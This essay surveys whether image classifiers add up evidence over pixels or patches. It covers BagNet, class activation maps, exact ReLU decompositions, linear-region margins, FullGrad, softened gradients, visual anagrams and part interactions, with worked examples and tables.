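In BagNet, the joint effect of several masks exactly equals the sum of their separate effects if the masks are at least q pixels apart. No q-pixel patch can then touch two masks, so at most one mask changes each patch's score, and the change is the same whether or not the other masks are there. Averaging over patches keeps the effects additive. In a network that combines distant parts of an image, masking one part can change how much another part matters, so the joint effect can differ from the sum by an amount called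 the interaction.

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, by filling each with its average colour. They computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation for a range of square sizes. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

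A high correlation is weaker evidence than equality, however. The table below uses made-up numbers for four images.

| Image | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The joint effect is always 5 plus half the sum, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1. Yet every image has an interaction, and in the first image the joint effect is three times the sum. This pattern could arise if an object had several parts that could stand in for each other, so that masking one part had little effect but masking all of them had a large one.

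The pattern also has fewer masks when they are larger. In a 224-pixel image, it has 196 masks if the squares are 8 pixels wide but at most 16 if they are 32 pixels wide. With a single mask, the two sides of the equation would be equal for any network, so some of the agreement at larger sizes may come from having fewer masks that could interact. This can't explain the difference between VGG-16 and the deeper networks, though, because all of them were tested with the same masks. That comparison is probably the most informative part of the test, and it is evidence against the patch view for the more accurate networks.

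### When the arrangement of patches matters

BagNet cannot use the arrangement of its patches. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, measured how much a network gains from using this arrangement. They trained ResNets with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide on ImageNet, on photographs of animals and on hand-drawn sketches. They froze these networks and fed their features into a second network that covered the whole image. One version of the second network received the features in their original positions, and another received them in random positions that stayed fixed throughout training. Scrambling features rather than pixels avoids creating artificial edges in the image.

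If the evidence added up over patches, the second network would gain nothing from having the features in the right places. On sketches, which have no texture, the gain was large when the patches were small. On ImageNet and the animal photographs, the gain was fairly small, and it disappeared when the features were scrambled. A version of the second network made only of 1-by-1 filters, which cannot combine different positions, improved accuracy only slightly on each of the three datasets. The gain therefore came from combining features across positions, not from the extra layers.

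The average gain on ImageNet is small, but classes differ widely. For each class, the team compared a combined measure of precision and recall with and without scrambling at test time. With 11-pixel patches, some ImageNet classes kept 91% of their original value and others only 5%. The least affected classes included zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, which have distinctive surface patterns, while the most affected included water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart.

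Classes of the second kind were very sensitive to scrambling only in networks with small receptive fields. A larger patch can contain enough of a horse cart to be good evidence by itself, so the arrangement of patches matters less. Even for sketches, making the patches wider than 47 pixels (a square of about 4% of the image) had only a limited effect. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects.

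Their results suggest that the right patch size depends on the class. But the claim that evidence adds up over patches becomes weaker as the patches get bigger, because it would be true of every classifier if a patch could be as large as the whole image.

### An exact sum over the last grid

Many ordinary classifiers do end with an exact sum. The last convolution layer of such a network produces a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, with a list of numbers in each cell. Global average pooling averages these lists over all the cells, and a linear classifier turns the result into class scores. If h is the list in a cell, W the classifier's weights and b its biases, then

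class scores = W × (average of h) + b = average of (W × h + b)

The right-hand side applies the classifier to each cell separately and then averages the results. The two sides are equal because averaging and the classifier are both linear, so their order makes no difference. This holds for every image, with the same W and b.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to draw class activation maps, which show how much each cell contributes to a class score. They enlarged the grid to the size of the photograph. In a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

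The method didn't apply directly to AlexNet or VGG, because their fully connected layers combine all the cells non-linearly. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with one new convolution layer, pooling and a linear classifier, then trained the networks further. The share of images whose top class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolution layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. Neither original network's class score is an exact sum over the cells, even though VGG-16 is the network that behaves most like BagNet.

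Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the classifier to single cells in five networks that have the exact sum. The right class came first in at least one cell on the object for 94 to 95% of ImageNet validation images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of images correctly, but the right class came first in at least one cell for 38.9%. Karjauv interprets this as evidence that many errors arise when averaging dilutes evidence present in a few cells. That seems plausible, although the right class has 49 chances to come first in an image with 49 cells.

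The cell scores also show that adding up evidence is different from counting each cell's top class as a vote. ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the validation images correctly, yet the right class came first in only 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the object's bounding box. A class can have the highest average score without coming first in many cells. Suppose class A scores 4 in each of three cells, and in each cell a different rival scores 5 while the other rivals score 0. A comes first in none of the cells, but its average is 4 and each rival's is 5/3.

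The exact sum also requires a linear classifier, which a network doesn't need for good accuracy. Karjauv trained an 18-layer ResNet with a three-layer non-linear classifier after pooling. Its accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 70.5% for the linear version, but the share of cells on the object where the right class ranked first fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. One explanation Karjauv offers is that the non-linear classifier relies on combinations of features that are only present together after pooling.

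### From cells to patches

In BagNet, each cell's score is evidence from the part of the photograph underneath it, because the cell depends only on its own small patch. In an ordinary network, the score can't be attributed to that patch alone, because the layers below the grid have already mixed information from different places. Brendel and Bethge make this objection to class activation maps, and Karjauv acknowledges that the cells are not strictly independent.

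The overlap can be large because the cells have wide receptive fields. According to Araujo and colleagues, a cell's receptive field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,507 in ResNet-152. The photographs are usually 224 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 cell's receptive field extends about 241 pixels in each direction, so even a corner cell can draw on the whole image. The sum over cells is still exact, but each term may depend on every pixel.

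In practice, each cell depends mostly on an area smaller than its full receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence on a unit as the slope of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. They showed mathematically, for simplified networks, that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve. In a ResNet trained to label street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

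This somewhat supports treating the cells as rough locations. But a circle 150 pixels across would cover about a third of a 224-pixel photograph, far more than BagNet's largest patch. Slopes also describe only small changes to the image, and a large change, such as covering an object, could affect cells further away.

Karjauv's experiments with covered objects show such effects. Two of the five networks, Swin and MaxViT, use self-attention, which lets each position take in information from other positions. With these two networks, the right class ranked first in at least one cell outside the object's box for about 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the share fell to 35.8% for Swin and 37.9% for MaxViT. Much of the apparent background evidence had therefore come from the object. The share for ResNet-50 fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%, but for EfficientNet, another convolutional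 network, it fell from 55.3% to 24.6%.

Covering an object can also create evidence elsewhere. When Karjauv covered the spider in a photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50's top class for several cells on the web changed from "spider web" to "garden spider". The cover itself seems to have caused this, because the web cells stayed at "spider web" when an image generator painted the spider out instead. Covering the same area of the spider-free picture then switched some of them again. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a change in one place can alter the evidence in another.

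Accuracy alone doesn't determine where the scores fall on the grid. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through self-attention. Most of these networks classify the image from an extra "class token" that gathers information from the patches, so their output isn't an exact average of the cell scores. The team applied the classifier to each patch position anyway and compared the correct class's average score on the object with its average on the background. The object scored higher for 98.4% of images in a standard model, ViT-B/16, but for only 1.4% in another accurate model, DeiT-S/16. They also proved that a toy transformer can carry out the same optimal classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights, some of which put the higher scores on the object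 and others on the background.

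## The view that the sum holds only for one image at a time

Pixel voting and patch averaging are claims about how a network reaches its answer, but a more sceptical position treats the pixel sum as a by-product of the arithmetic. Any ReLU network's output for an image can be written as an exact sum over pixels, and the same formula holds for images with very similar pixel values. On this view, finding such a sum is no evidence of how the network classifies images, because the sum would exist whatever method the network used.

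The algebra demands very little. A network with random weights, whose answers are worthless, also has an exact sum for every image. So does a network built for a task in which adding up pixels makes no sense. Two ReLUs are enough to measure how different two pixels are:

score = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

For the image (0.9, 0.2), only the first unit is on, and the score of 0.7 is 0.9 from the first pixel minus 0.2 from the second. A map of the contributions would show the bright pixel counting for "different" and the dark one against it. For the image (0.2, 0.9), the signs swap. Neither pixel is evidence by itself, since a value of 0.9 can go with a high score or a score of zero, depending on the other pixel. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show that the network is comparing the pixels.

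Only one F and one r reproduce the scores around an image, but a linear explanation can also use only some of the hidden units. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a linear model from a chosen subset of these units, and different subsets give different explanations of the same input.

### The same split at every layer

Chen and colleagues motivate their exact decomposition with a classifier that multiplies two inputs and assigns them to a class if the product exceeds 1. When the inputs are 0.1 and 20, the product is 2. The slope is 20 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. Judged by slope alone, the first input looks 200 times as important, although the product exceeds 1 mainly because the second input is large. They conclude that an input's contribution should be its slope times its value.

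In their own example, though, this gives the two inputs equal contributions. The first gets 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the second gets 0.1 × 20 = 2. These add up to 4, twice the score, so the constant has to be −2. It is hard to see what a correct split would be, because the effect of each factor depends entirely on the other.

The part of a ReLU network above any given layer is also piecewise affine, so the same split works there, with that layer's values in place of the pixels. Chen and colleagues used this to track the constant through VGG-19, VGG-19 with batch normalization, and ResNet-101. They averaged the ratio of the constant to the class score over 300 random photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection with 20 object classes. In the first convolution layers, the constant was about 0.6 to 1 times the score. It then fell steadily in the plain VGG-19. In the other two networks, it was far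 more dominant early on and dropped more abruptly near the output.

Some fall is expected, because a split at a later layer collects only the biases after it. That doesn't explain the difference between the networks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to batch normalization. In the averages that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues reported for VGG-19 at the input, however, the constant's share was almost the same with and without batch normalization. The two teams used different photographs and averaged over classes differently, so the contrast may depend on those choices.

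Chen and colleagues also interpret a large constant as a sign of robustness, but a score that comes mostly from the constant can still be sensitive to small changes in the image. Such changes don't affect the constant, but the pixels can have very large slopes whose contributions cancel in the original image. For example, if a score has weights of 100 and −100 and both pixels are 1, the pixels contribute nothing in total and the constant is the whole score, yet raising the first pixel by 0.01 changes the score by 1.

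Chen and colleagues also tested whether the contributions identify the parts of a photograph that the network needs. They compared the contributions with Grad-CAM, a popular method that loses detail about location because it averages a layer's slopes over all positions. For 100 random Pascal VOC photographs, they computed both maps at the fourth block of convolution layers in VGG-19. They kept the highest-ranked 30% of pixels in each map, set the rest to zero and ran the masked image through the network. The overlap between the top five classes for the masked image and those for the whole photograph was 35% with the exact contributions and 17% with Grad-CAM.

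The exact contributions were clearly the better guide at that layer. However, the team chose the fourth block because the two methods differ a lot there, and the maps were similar at the fifth. An overlap of 35% means that fewer than two of the five classes remained on average, and the team reported no comparison with a random 30% of pixels. So contributions that were exact for the full photograph only modestly predicted what the network did when most of the photograph was missing.

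### How far an exact sum reaches

A masked photograph is a long way from the original. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, worked out how far an image can move before the exact sum may stop being exact. Within a linear region, the input to each hidden unit is itself a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The images at which the unit would switch therefore lie on a flat surface, and the region is the space that these surfaces enclose. The distance from an image to one unit's surface is

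distance = |input to the unit| / length of the unit's slope vector

where the slope vector holds the slopes of the unit's input with respect to every pixel. The smallest of these distances is the margin, the radius of the largest ball around the image that stays inside the region. For the image (1, 2) in the two-pixel network of the first section, the distances are 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the margin is 0.71.

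The margins in a trained network are tiny. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network with four fully connected layers on MNIST, where it reached 98% accuracy. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. The median margin was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091.

These figures refer to the most damaging direction, in which many pixels may change at once. The team also measured how far any single pixel could change before the image left the region, and the median for the most sensitive pixel was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such networks, that is a little more than one of the 255 steps between blank and full ink. For about half the test digits, changing that pixel by two steps is enough to switch a unit. The exact sum for one handwritten 3 is therefore not guaranteed to hold for another 3, or for the same 3 moved sideways by a pixel.

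Training can make the regions larger. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that keeps hidden units away from their switching points:

| Training | Accuracy | Regions among 10,000 test images | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 |
| With penalty, other settings | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 |

Two equally accurate networks can thus have median margins that differ by a factor of 15. Region size seems to depend a good deal on how the network is trained, not only on what the task requires. Still, even the largest margins in the table are small, and nearly every image has its own sum.

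Margins took too much computation for photographs, so the team instead measured how much the slopes change near each photograph. They used an 18-layer ResNet, trained first on ImageNet and then on Caltech-256, which has photographs in 256 classes. For each of 1,024 test photographs, they let every colour value vary by up to 8/256 and added up the absolute changes in the slopes of the correct class's score. With random variations, the median of the average change was 777. When they searched for the variation that changed the slopes most, the median rose to 1,118. The penalty helped less than it had on digits, lowering these figures to 732 and 1,047.

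The totals are absolute, so they don't show how large the changes are relative to the original slopes. A total of 777 spread over about 268,000 colour values averages roughly 0.003 each, but small differences can add up. If two sets of slopes differ by 777 in total, their predictions for the effect of changing each colour value by up to 8/256 can differ by as much as 777 × 8/256 ≈ 24 points. This worst case requires every difference in slope to line up with the change in the image.

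### Why one number per pixel is not enough

Even if the sum can change from region to region, a single map for each region, with one number per pixel, cannot in general account for every score inside it. This follows from the impossibility result by Srinivas and Fleuret, mentioned in the first section. They call the requirement that the map stay the same throughout a region "weak dependence". Their notion of completeness is looser than a sum, because it only requires some rule that recovers the score from the map and the image together.

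The proof compares networks that share the same regions. A map that stays the same throughout a region can depend only on the region's K weights and its constant. These are K + 1 numbers, but the map holds only K, so two different linear functions must share a map. The rule would then return the same score for both functions at every image in the region. But linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and constant, which contradicts the assumption that the two were different.

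The counting step works only if the map varies continuously with the weights. Otherwise, someone could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, although nobody could read the result as an explanation.

The argument doesn't apply to a network without biases, because such a network's constant is zero in every region. The argument also fails if the map only has to explain the difference from a baseline in the same region, since the constants cancel. When regions are as small as those in the digit network, a blank baseline will hardly ever be in the same region as the image.

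Integrated gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence. The two-input function from the first section, which is x1 + 3·x2 while both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 once both exceed 1, shows how this happens. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the first quarter lies in the first piece and the rest in the second. The contributions are therefore

x1: 4 × (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3) = 4 × 2.5 = 10

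x2: 4 × (1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1) = 4 × 1.5 = 6

Two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the first piece. The average slopes are then 5/3 and 7/3, so the second input now has the larger one. Srinivas and Fleuret call this reversal counter-intuitive. A defender could answer that integrated gradients explains how the score rose from the baseline, not how it would respond to the next small change.

Their function is zero everywhere outside these two pieces, so it has jumps that no ReLU network could reproduce. But a small network gives the same two pieces without the jumps:

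f = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

It also illustrates the way out that Srinivas and Fleuret propose, which is to stop asking for one number per pixel. Their full gradient keeps the slope for each pixel and adds the separate bias terms that make up r:

score = sum over pixels of (slope × pixel) + sum over biases of (slope × bias)

To prove this, they treat every bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases left, so the result for bias-free networks applies. At (4, 4) in the small network, the pixels give 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16. The two biases of −1 have slopes of 2 and −2, so they add −2 and +2, and the total stays at 16. The pixel slopes and bias terms are the same wherever both inputs exceed 1, so the full gradient is constant in that region as well as complete.

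For a real network this is far too many numbers to show as one picture. But in a convolutional network each filter's bias terms form a small map, and Srinivas and Fleuret combine all of these maps into one, called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each map to between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps together. They describe this as letting the units vote independently on how important each location is. Because the sign has been removed, these votes concern only importance, unlike the class votes of Navarrete Michelini and colleagues.

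Combining the maps makes the impossibility result apply again, and one exact decomposition can produce different pictures depending on how the maps are combined. Taking absolute values worked well in tests that removed pixels from ImageNet photographs. It worked badly in a task that deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because the sign of the evidence is essential there.

### Almost straight over longer distances

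The frozen sum can still be useful outside its region, even when the region is small. A region ends as soon as one unit switches, and one unit among many thousands may have little effect on the score. Crossing a boundary can change the slope of a ReLU network's score but doesn't make the score jump. For example, a function of one input could have a slope that alternates between 1 and 0.99 every thousandth of the way from 0 to 1. It would have 1,000 linear regions in that range, yet a straight line with slope 1 from the same starting point would be off by only 0.005 at the far end.

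Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made a well-known case for near-linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). An adversarial example is an image with a small change chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to networks being too linear, rather than extremely non-linear.

The argument starts with a linear classifier. Suppose every pixel value changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the effect grows with the number of values even though each changes by only ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, changing each pixel value by 0.01 in this way raises the score by about 15.

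The fast gradient sign method applies the same recipe to a deep network:

changed image = image + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to each pixel)

Training reduces the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The method computes all the slopes in one backward pass and uses them for the whole step. This step fools many networks, though it should have little effect if the slopes became meaningless as soon as the image left its linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the class scores for one handwritten digit changed in nearly straight lines over long stretches in the direction of the step.

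This makes a decent case that some networks are roughly linear well beyond a single region, but the attack's success is weaker evidence than it may seem. The attack could work even if the linear prediction were off by half, because the scores only have to keep moving the right way to change the answer. The method also chooses the direction that makes the linear effect as large as possible, so any nonlinear effect looks small by comparison. In other directions the linear effect may be close to zero, and nonlinear effects could then account for most of the change.

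Lee and colleagues altered 1,024 photographs to disturb a ResNet's slopes as much as possible, and only 42 received a new label. The predictions were fairly stable while the slopes shifted. A pixel map displays the slopes, so it can change a lot between two images for which the network's predictions are almost the same. Even if the scores change linearly around one photograph, that is no reason to expect the same weights around another.

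### Looking for a smoother model beneath the slopes

*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) proposes that the unstable part of the slopes may be noise covering something more regular, and offers a way to remove the noise. Two nearly identical images on either side of a region's boundary have almost equal scores, but their slopes can differ greatly, as long as multiplying the difference by the image and adding up the products gives almost zero. Ordinary training does little to keep such differences small. A unit that is barely on adds its full slope to the map, and one that is barely off adds nothing.

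The method, called excitation pullbacks, runs the network normally on the image and then changes only the backward pass. In place of a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, it multiplies by

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−z / 0.3))

where z is the unit's input. A unit with z = 0.03 gets a gate of about 0.52 and one with z = −0.03 gets about 0.48, so crossing the boundary hardly matters. At z = 1.5 the gate is 0.99, and at −1.5 it is below 0.01.

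The original evidence was mostly visual. Satkiewicz took photographs from five ImageNet classes and changed them step by step along the softened slopes for a target class, using ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. After about five steps, recognizable features of the target class appeared in places that suited the photograph. Ordinary slopes gave much noisier results. Replacing 0.3 with other values between roughly 0.15 and 0.5 made little difference.

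A later version of the paper adds measurements on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The softened maps beat their ordinary counterparts in 46 of 60 comparisons across four kinds of map, five measures and three networks. Two of the measures test how well a map predicts the effect of changing the image. Infidelity is the squared error in the map's prediction of how the score changes when random square patches are replaced, after the map is rescaled to fit as well as possible. Faithfulness correlation compares the map's total over the masked patches with the resulting drop in score.

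| Network | Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Ordinary slopes | 100.1 | 0.457 |
| VGG-11 | Softened slopes | 16.3 | 0.606 |
| VGG-11 | Integrated gradients | 75.8 | 0.434 |
| Vision transformer (PVT) | Ordinary slopes | 8.9 | 0.105 |
| Vision transformer (PVT) | Softened slopes | 6.3 | 0.119 |
| Vision transformer (PVT) | Integrated gradients | 12.6 | 0.068 |

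This is a substantial improvement for VGG-11, and it supports the idea that barely active units add noise to the slopes. But the rescaling makes the infidelity test easier, since a map has to get only the relative sizes of the effects right. On the transformer, the correlation is 0.119, so the softened map predicts very little about the effect of masking patches. The softened contributions also don't necessarily add up to the class score, and Satkiewicz notes that using them to choose the class may change the prediction.

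The larger claim builds on the sum over paths from the section on pixel votes. In a trained network, the weights along each path are the same for every image, so only the pixels and the gates vary. Satkiewicz hypothesizes that the set of open paths for each image mostly settles early in training. From then on, the network would behave like a noisy kernel machine, a model that applies a fixed non-linear transformation to its input and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The softened slopes would approximate the slopes of this more regular model.

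Satkiewicz (2025) presented the idea on the online forum LessWrong in August, writing that deep networks may contain an "implicitly linear model". Readers objected that networks are not linear, and that linear models can't do what people want networks for. Satkiewicz replied that the model is linear in the transformed features, not in the pixels. Another objection was that attractive saliency maps have misled researchers before, so striking pictures are weak evidence. Satkiewicz answered that the theory gives a reason to trust these maps.

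That answer depends on the hypothesis, which still lacks a direct test. The later version of the paper moves it to an appendix and leaves a systematic investigation to future work. No independent group seems to have tested it. The new measurements show that softened slopes are often better explanations, but don't track when the paths settle during training.

One reader remarked that the networks are only locally linear and that much of what is interesting lies in the non-linearity. This objection would hold even if the hypothesis were right, because the terms in the weighted sum over paths would not be independent contributions from single pixels. Whether a path is open depends on the units along it, and those units respond to many other pixels, so a pixel's contribution through that path depends on the rest of the image. Satkiewicz's own analysis attributes most of the network's expressive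 power to these gates.

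## The view that combinations of image parts decide the class

A fourth view is that the class depends mainly on combinations of image parts. An eye, a beak and a wing may each be weak evidence for "bird" but strong evidence when they appear together in the right places. If so, any way of dividing the score among separate parts will describe the decision poorly.

The best evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. One rearranges the pieces of a picture so that they show something else, and the other hides parts of a photograph in many combinations to measure how much the effect of one part depends on the other parts.

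### Two animals from the same pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures that show different animals but consist of the same 16 square pieces, rearranged in a 4-by-4 grid. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture using a prompt for one animal, and the noise in the rearranged picture using a prompt for another. The procedure then moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places, combines the two estimates and uses the result to remove some of the noise. After many steps, the picture matches one prompt in its original order and the other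 when rearranged. All the prompts specify black paint on a grey background, so colour and fur do little to identify the animal.

Now consider a classifier that scores each piece separately and adds up the scores. If g(p) is the score that piece p gets for some class, then

class score = g(p1) + g(p2) + … + g(p16)

Rearranging the pieces only changes the order of the terms, so both pictures get the same total for every class. The classifier therefore has to give them the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. This is true however complicated g is, so even a deep network would fail if it processed each piece separately.

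The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which a classifier labels both pictures correctly. The test has 72 pairs and nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Since ImageNet has several classes for each animal, the team used the highest class score as the animal's score. Random guessing would get both pictures right in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%. A classifier that adds up scores for whole pieces would get 0%, because it never gives the two pictures different labels.

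### Which networks recognize both animals

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CSS (%) | Pairs right out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96 | 77.78 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1 | 61.11 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.35 | 23.61 | 17 |
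| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | – | 16.67 | 12 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Labelled images | 61.28 | 5.5 | 4 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Labelled images | 55.08 | 1.38 | 1 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Labelled images | 41.38 | 2.78 | 2 |

The best networks came close to the scores of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The vision transformer SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, also a vision transformer, learned to produce similar outputs for small and large crops of the same image. Doshi and colleagues think both kinds of training encourage a network to relate local parts to the whole. When the team repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the original 72 pairs, which suggests that the smaller set gave reliable scores.

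SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognized both animals in more than three times as many pairs. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without being very good at using the arrangement of large parts.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, overstates the result when it describes convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on labelled images as failing the test. In the 2025 study, versions of ViT-B/16 whose attention used the relative positions of patches scored between 38.89% and 52.77%, so the network's design matters as well as its training. Even ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right, while guessing would be expected to get only one.

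A low score also doesn't prove that a network ignores arrangement, because these paintings may be hard for it to classify. If it labelled a random half of the pictures correctly, it would get both right in about 25% of pairs, close to the ordinary ViT-B/16's score. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can label single pictures successfully. This weakens the objection, but a classifier that ignored arrangement could also get up to half of the single pictures right.

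They therefore also compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a caption-trained transformer with a CSS of 77.78%, pictures made from the same pieces had more similar representations than pictures made from different pieces. By the last layers, shared pieces made no difference, and two pictures of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces had more influence than showing the same animal, even in the last layer. This is fairly good evidence that ResNet-50 relies more on local content than the best transformers do, which fits the patch view.

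### Limiting how far attention can reach

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through self-attention, so researchers can block some of these exchanges to see the effect. DINOv2-B/14 divides a 224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues altered the attention in one layer at a time, limiting each patch to information either from patches within one or two steps or from patches beyond that distance. The class token, which is used to produce the network's answer, could still attend to every patch.

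When patches in DINOv2's middle layers could attend only to their neighbours, the CSS fell sharply. Blocking only the neighbours had little or no effect. DINOv2 therefore relies on information that travels further than two patches to recognize both animals, and most of this exchange happens in the middle of the network. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

But the two conditions don't remove equal amounts of information. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, so attending only to these removes at least 243 patches, while blocking them removes at most 13. Part of the difference in results could come from the number of patches removed rather than their distance.

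Two steps also cover only 28 pixels, while each piece of the anagram is 64 pixels wide. Limiting attention to two steps therefore disrupts the processing within each piece as well as the comparison between pieces. A limit of about five steps would better test whether the network has to combine separate pieces.

### Evidence at the seams

Moving the pieces creates new borders between them, and a small patch that covers a border shows something different in each picture. A network could in principle recognize both animals by adding up evidence from these borders, without relating distant parts. BagNet is a good test of this because it adds up class scores over small overlapping patches, which can cover the borders. The three BagNets got between one and four pairs right, so the borders seem to help them very little.

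Cropping gives a local classifier another small way to tell the arrangements apart. The team cropped the finished pictures from 256 pixels wide to 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side and about 23% of the area. Because different pieces lie along the edges in each arrangement, the cropped pictures don't contain exactly the same material. The team also mentions rotating the pieces, although its formula only moves them, and a rotated piece could get a different score. The argument that both totals must be equal therefore holds exactly only for whole, unrotated pieces. BagNet failed even with all of these advantages.

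That doesn't rule out every local solution. BagNet learned from photographs, where texture helps, and the anagrams were designed to have almost no useful texture. BagNet is also less accurate than the other networks in the table, even on photographs. A classifier that added up patches 100 pixels wide would cover larger parts of several pieces at once, and might do much better. The results count against adding up evidence from patches as small as BagNet's, which is the most definite version of the patch view.

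### What the anagrams imply for pixels

The equal-totals argument applies only to sums that ignore position. A linear classifier on raw pixels has a separate weight for each position, so moving a piece changes its contribution, and the two pictures can get different scores. The low accuracy of linear classifiers on photographs is much better evidence against fixed pixel weights than the anagrams are.

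The anagrams are also compatible with an exact sum for each picture, since each arrangement can have its own pixel weights. But if a network labels both pictures correctly, some contributions must change when the pieces move, unless the constant term accounts for the different labels. A patch of black paint might count toward "wolf" in one arrangement and "elephant" in the other. That is hard to reconcile with pixels contributing independently, unless each contribution depends only on the pixel's own value and position.

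A network that can use the arrangement of parts may not do so on ordinary photographs. A photograph of a tiger contains stripes as well as a tiger's shape, so the network may not need the shape. CSS had correlations of 0.73 to 0.83 with four other measures, including accuracy on noisy images and reliance on the object over the background, which suggests that it captures something that matters beyond the anagrams. But the networks also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect both CSS and the other measures. Measuring the role of combinations in a particular photograph requires changing that photograph.

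### The interaction of two parts in context

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, did this by dividing an image into parts and hiding some of them. For a given class, let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are visible. To find the interaction between parts i and j when the parts in S are also visible, one compares four versions of the image:

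interaction given S = v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

The interaction between parts i and j is the effect of revealing i when j is visible, minus the effect of revealing i when j is hidden. The order-m interaction is the average of this difference over every set S of m other visible parts. Order 0 measures the interaction with no other parts visible, and the highest order, n − 2 for an image with n parts, measures it with all other parts visible.

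As an example, suppose a picture of a bird has three parts, and a classifier gives these made-up scores for "bird":

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Eye | 1 |
| Beak | 1 |
| Wing | 2 |
| Eye and beak | 5 |
| Eye and wing | 3 |
| Beak and wing | 3 |
| All three | 9 |

With the wing hidden, the interaction between the eye and the beak is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. With the wing visible, it is 9 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 5. The interaction between the eye and the wing is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 when the beak is hidden and 9 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 2 when the beak is visible. The interaction between the beak and the wing is also 0 when the eye is hidden and 2 when the eye is visible.

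The full score can be written as a sum of single-part effects and interactions of every order:

score = v(nothing visible) + sum of single-part effects + sum over orders m of [weight(m) × sum of order-m interactions over all pairs]

The effect of a single part is the change in score when it appears alone. If each pair counts once, then

weight(m) = 2(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))

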